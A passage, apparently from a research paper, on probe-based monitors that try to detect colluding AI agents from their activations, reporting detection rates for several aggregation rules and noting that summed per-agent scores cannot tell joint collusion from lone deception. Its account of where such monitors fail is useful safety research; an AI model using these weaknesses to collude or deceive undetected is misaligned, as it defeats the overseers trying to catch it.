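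where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the densities of colluders' and honest agents' scores. The subgroup with the highest total consists of the agents with a positive $\ell_i$, so the monitor doesn't have to search every subgroup. With the probe trained on refusers, this rule caught 85% of attempts and the highest score alone caught 86%. Another rule, which compares a subgroup's average score with everyone else's, named the colluders exactly without knowing how many there were. On this benchmark, however, that mostly meant naming the agents who had received the instruction.

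Adding separate terms for each agent also can't show that the agents are acting together. Two agents who each deceive the group alone can have the same scores, and so the same total, as two who have made a deal. In an early version of Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, a probe flagged every "colluder" even though each had no partners. To detect joint action, a monitor would need to use how the agents' activations vary together, much as measures of synergy do with behaviour. Of the five rules that Rose and colleagues tested, only similarity compares the agents' activations directly with one another, and its AUROC ranged from 0.28 on one task to 1.00 on another with the same model.
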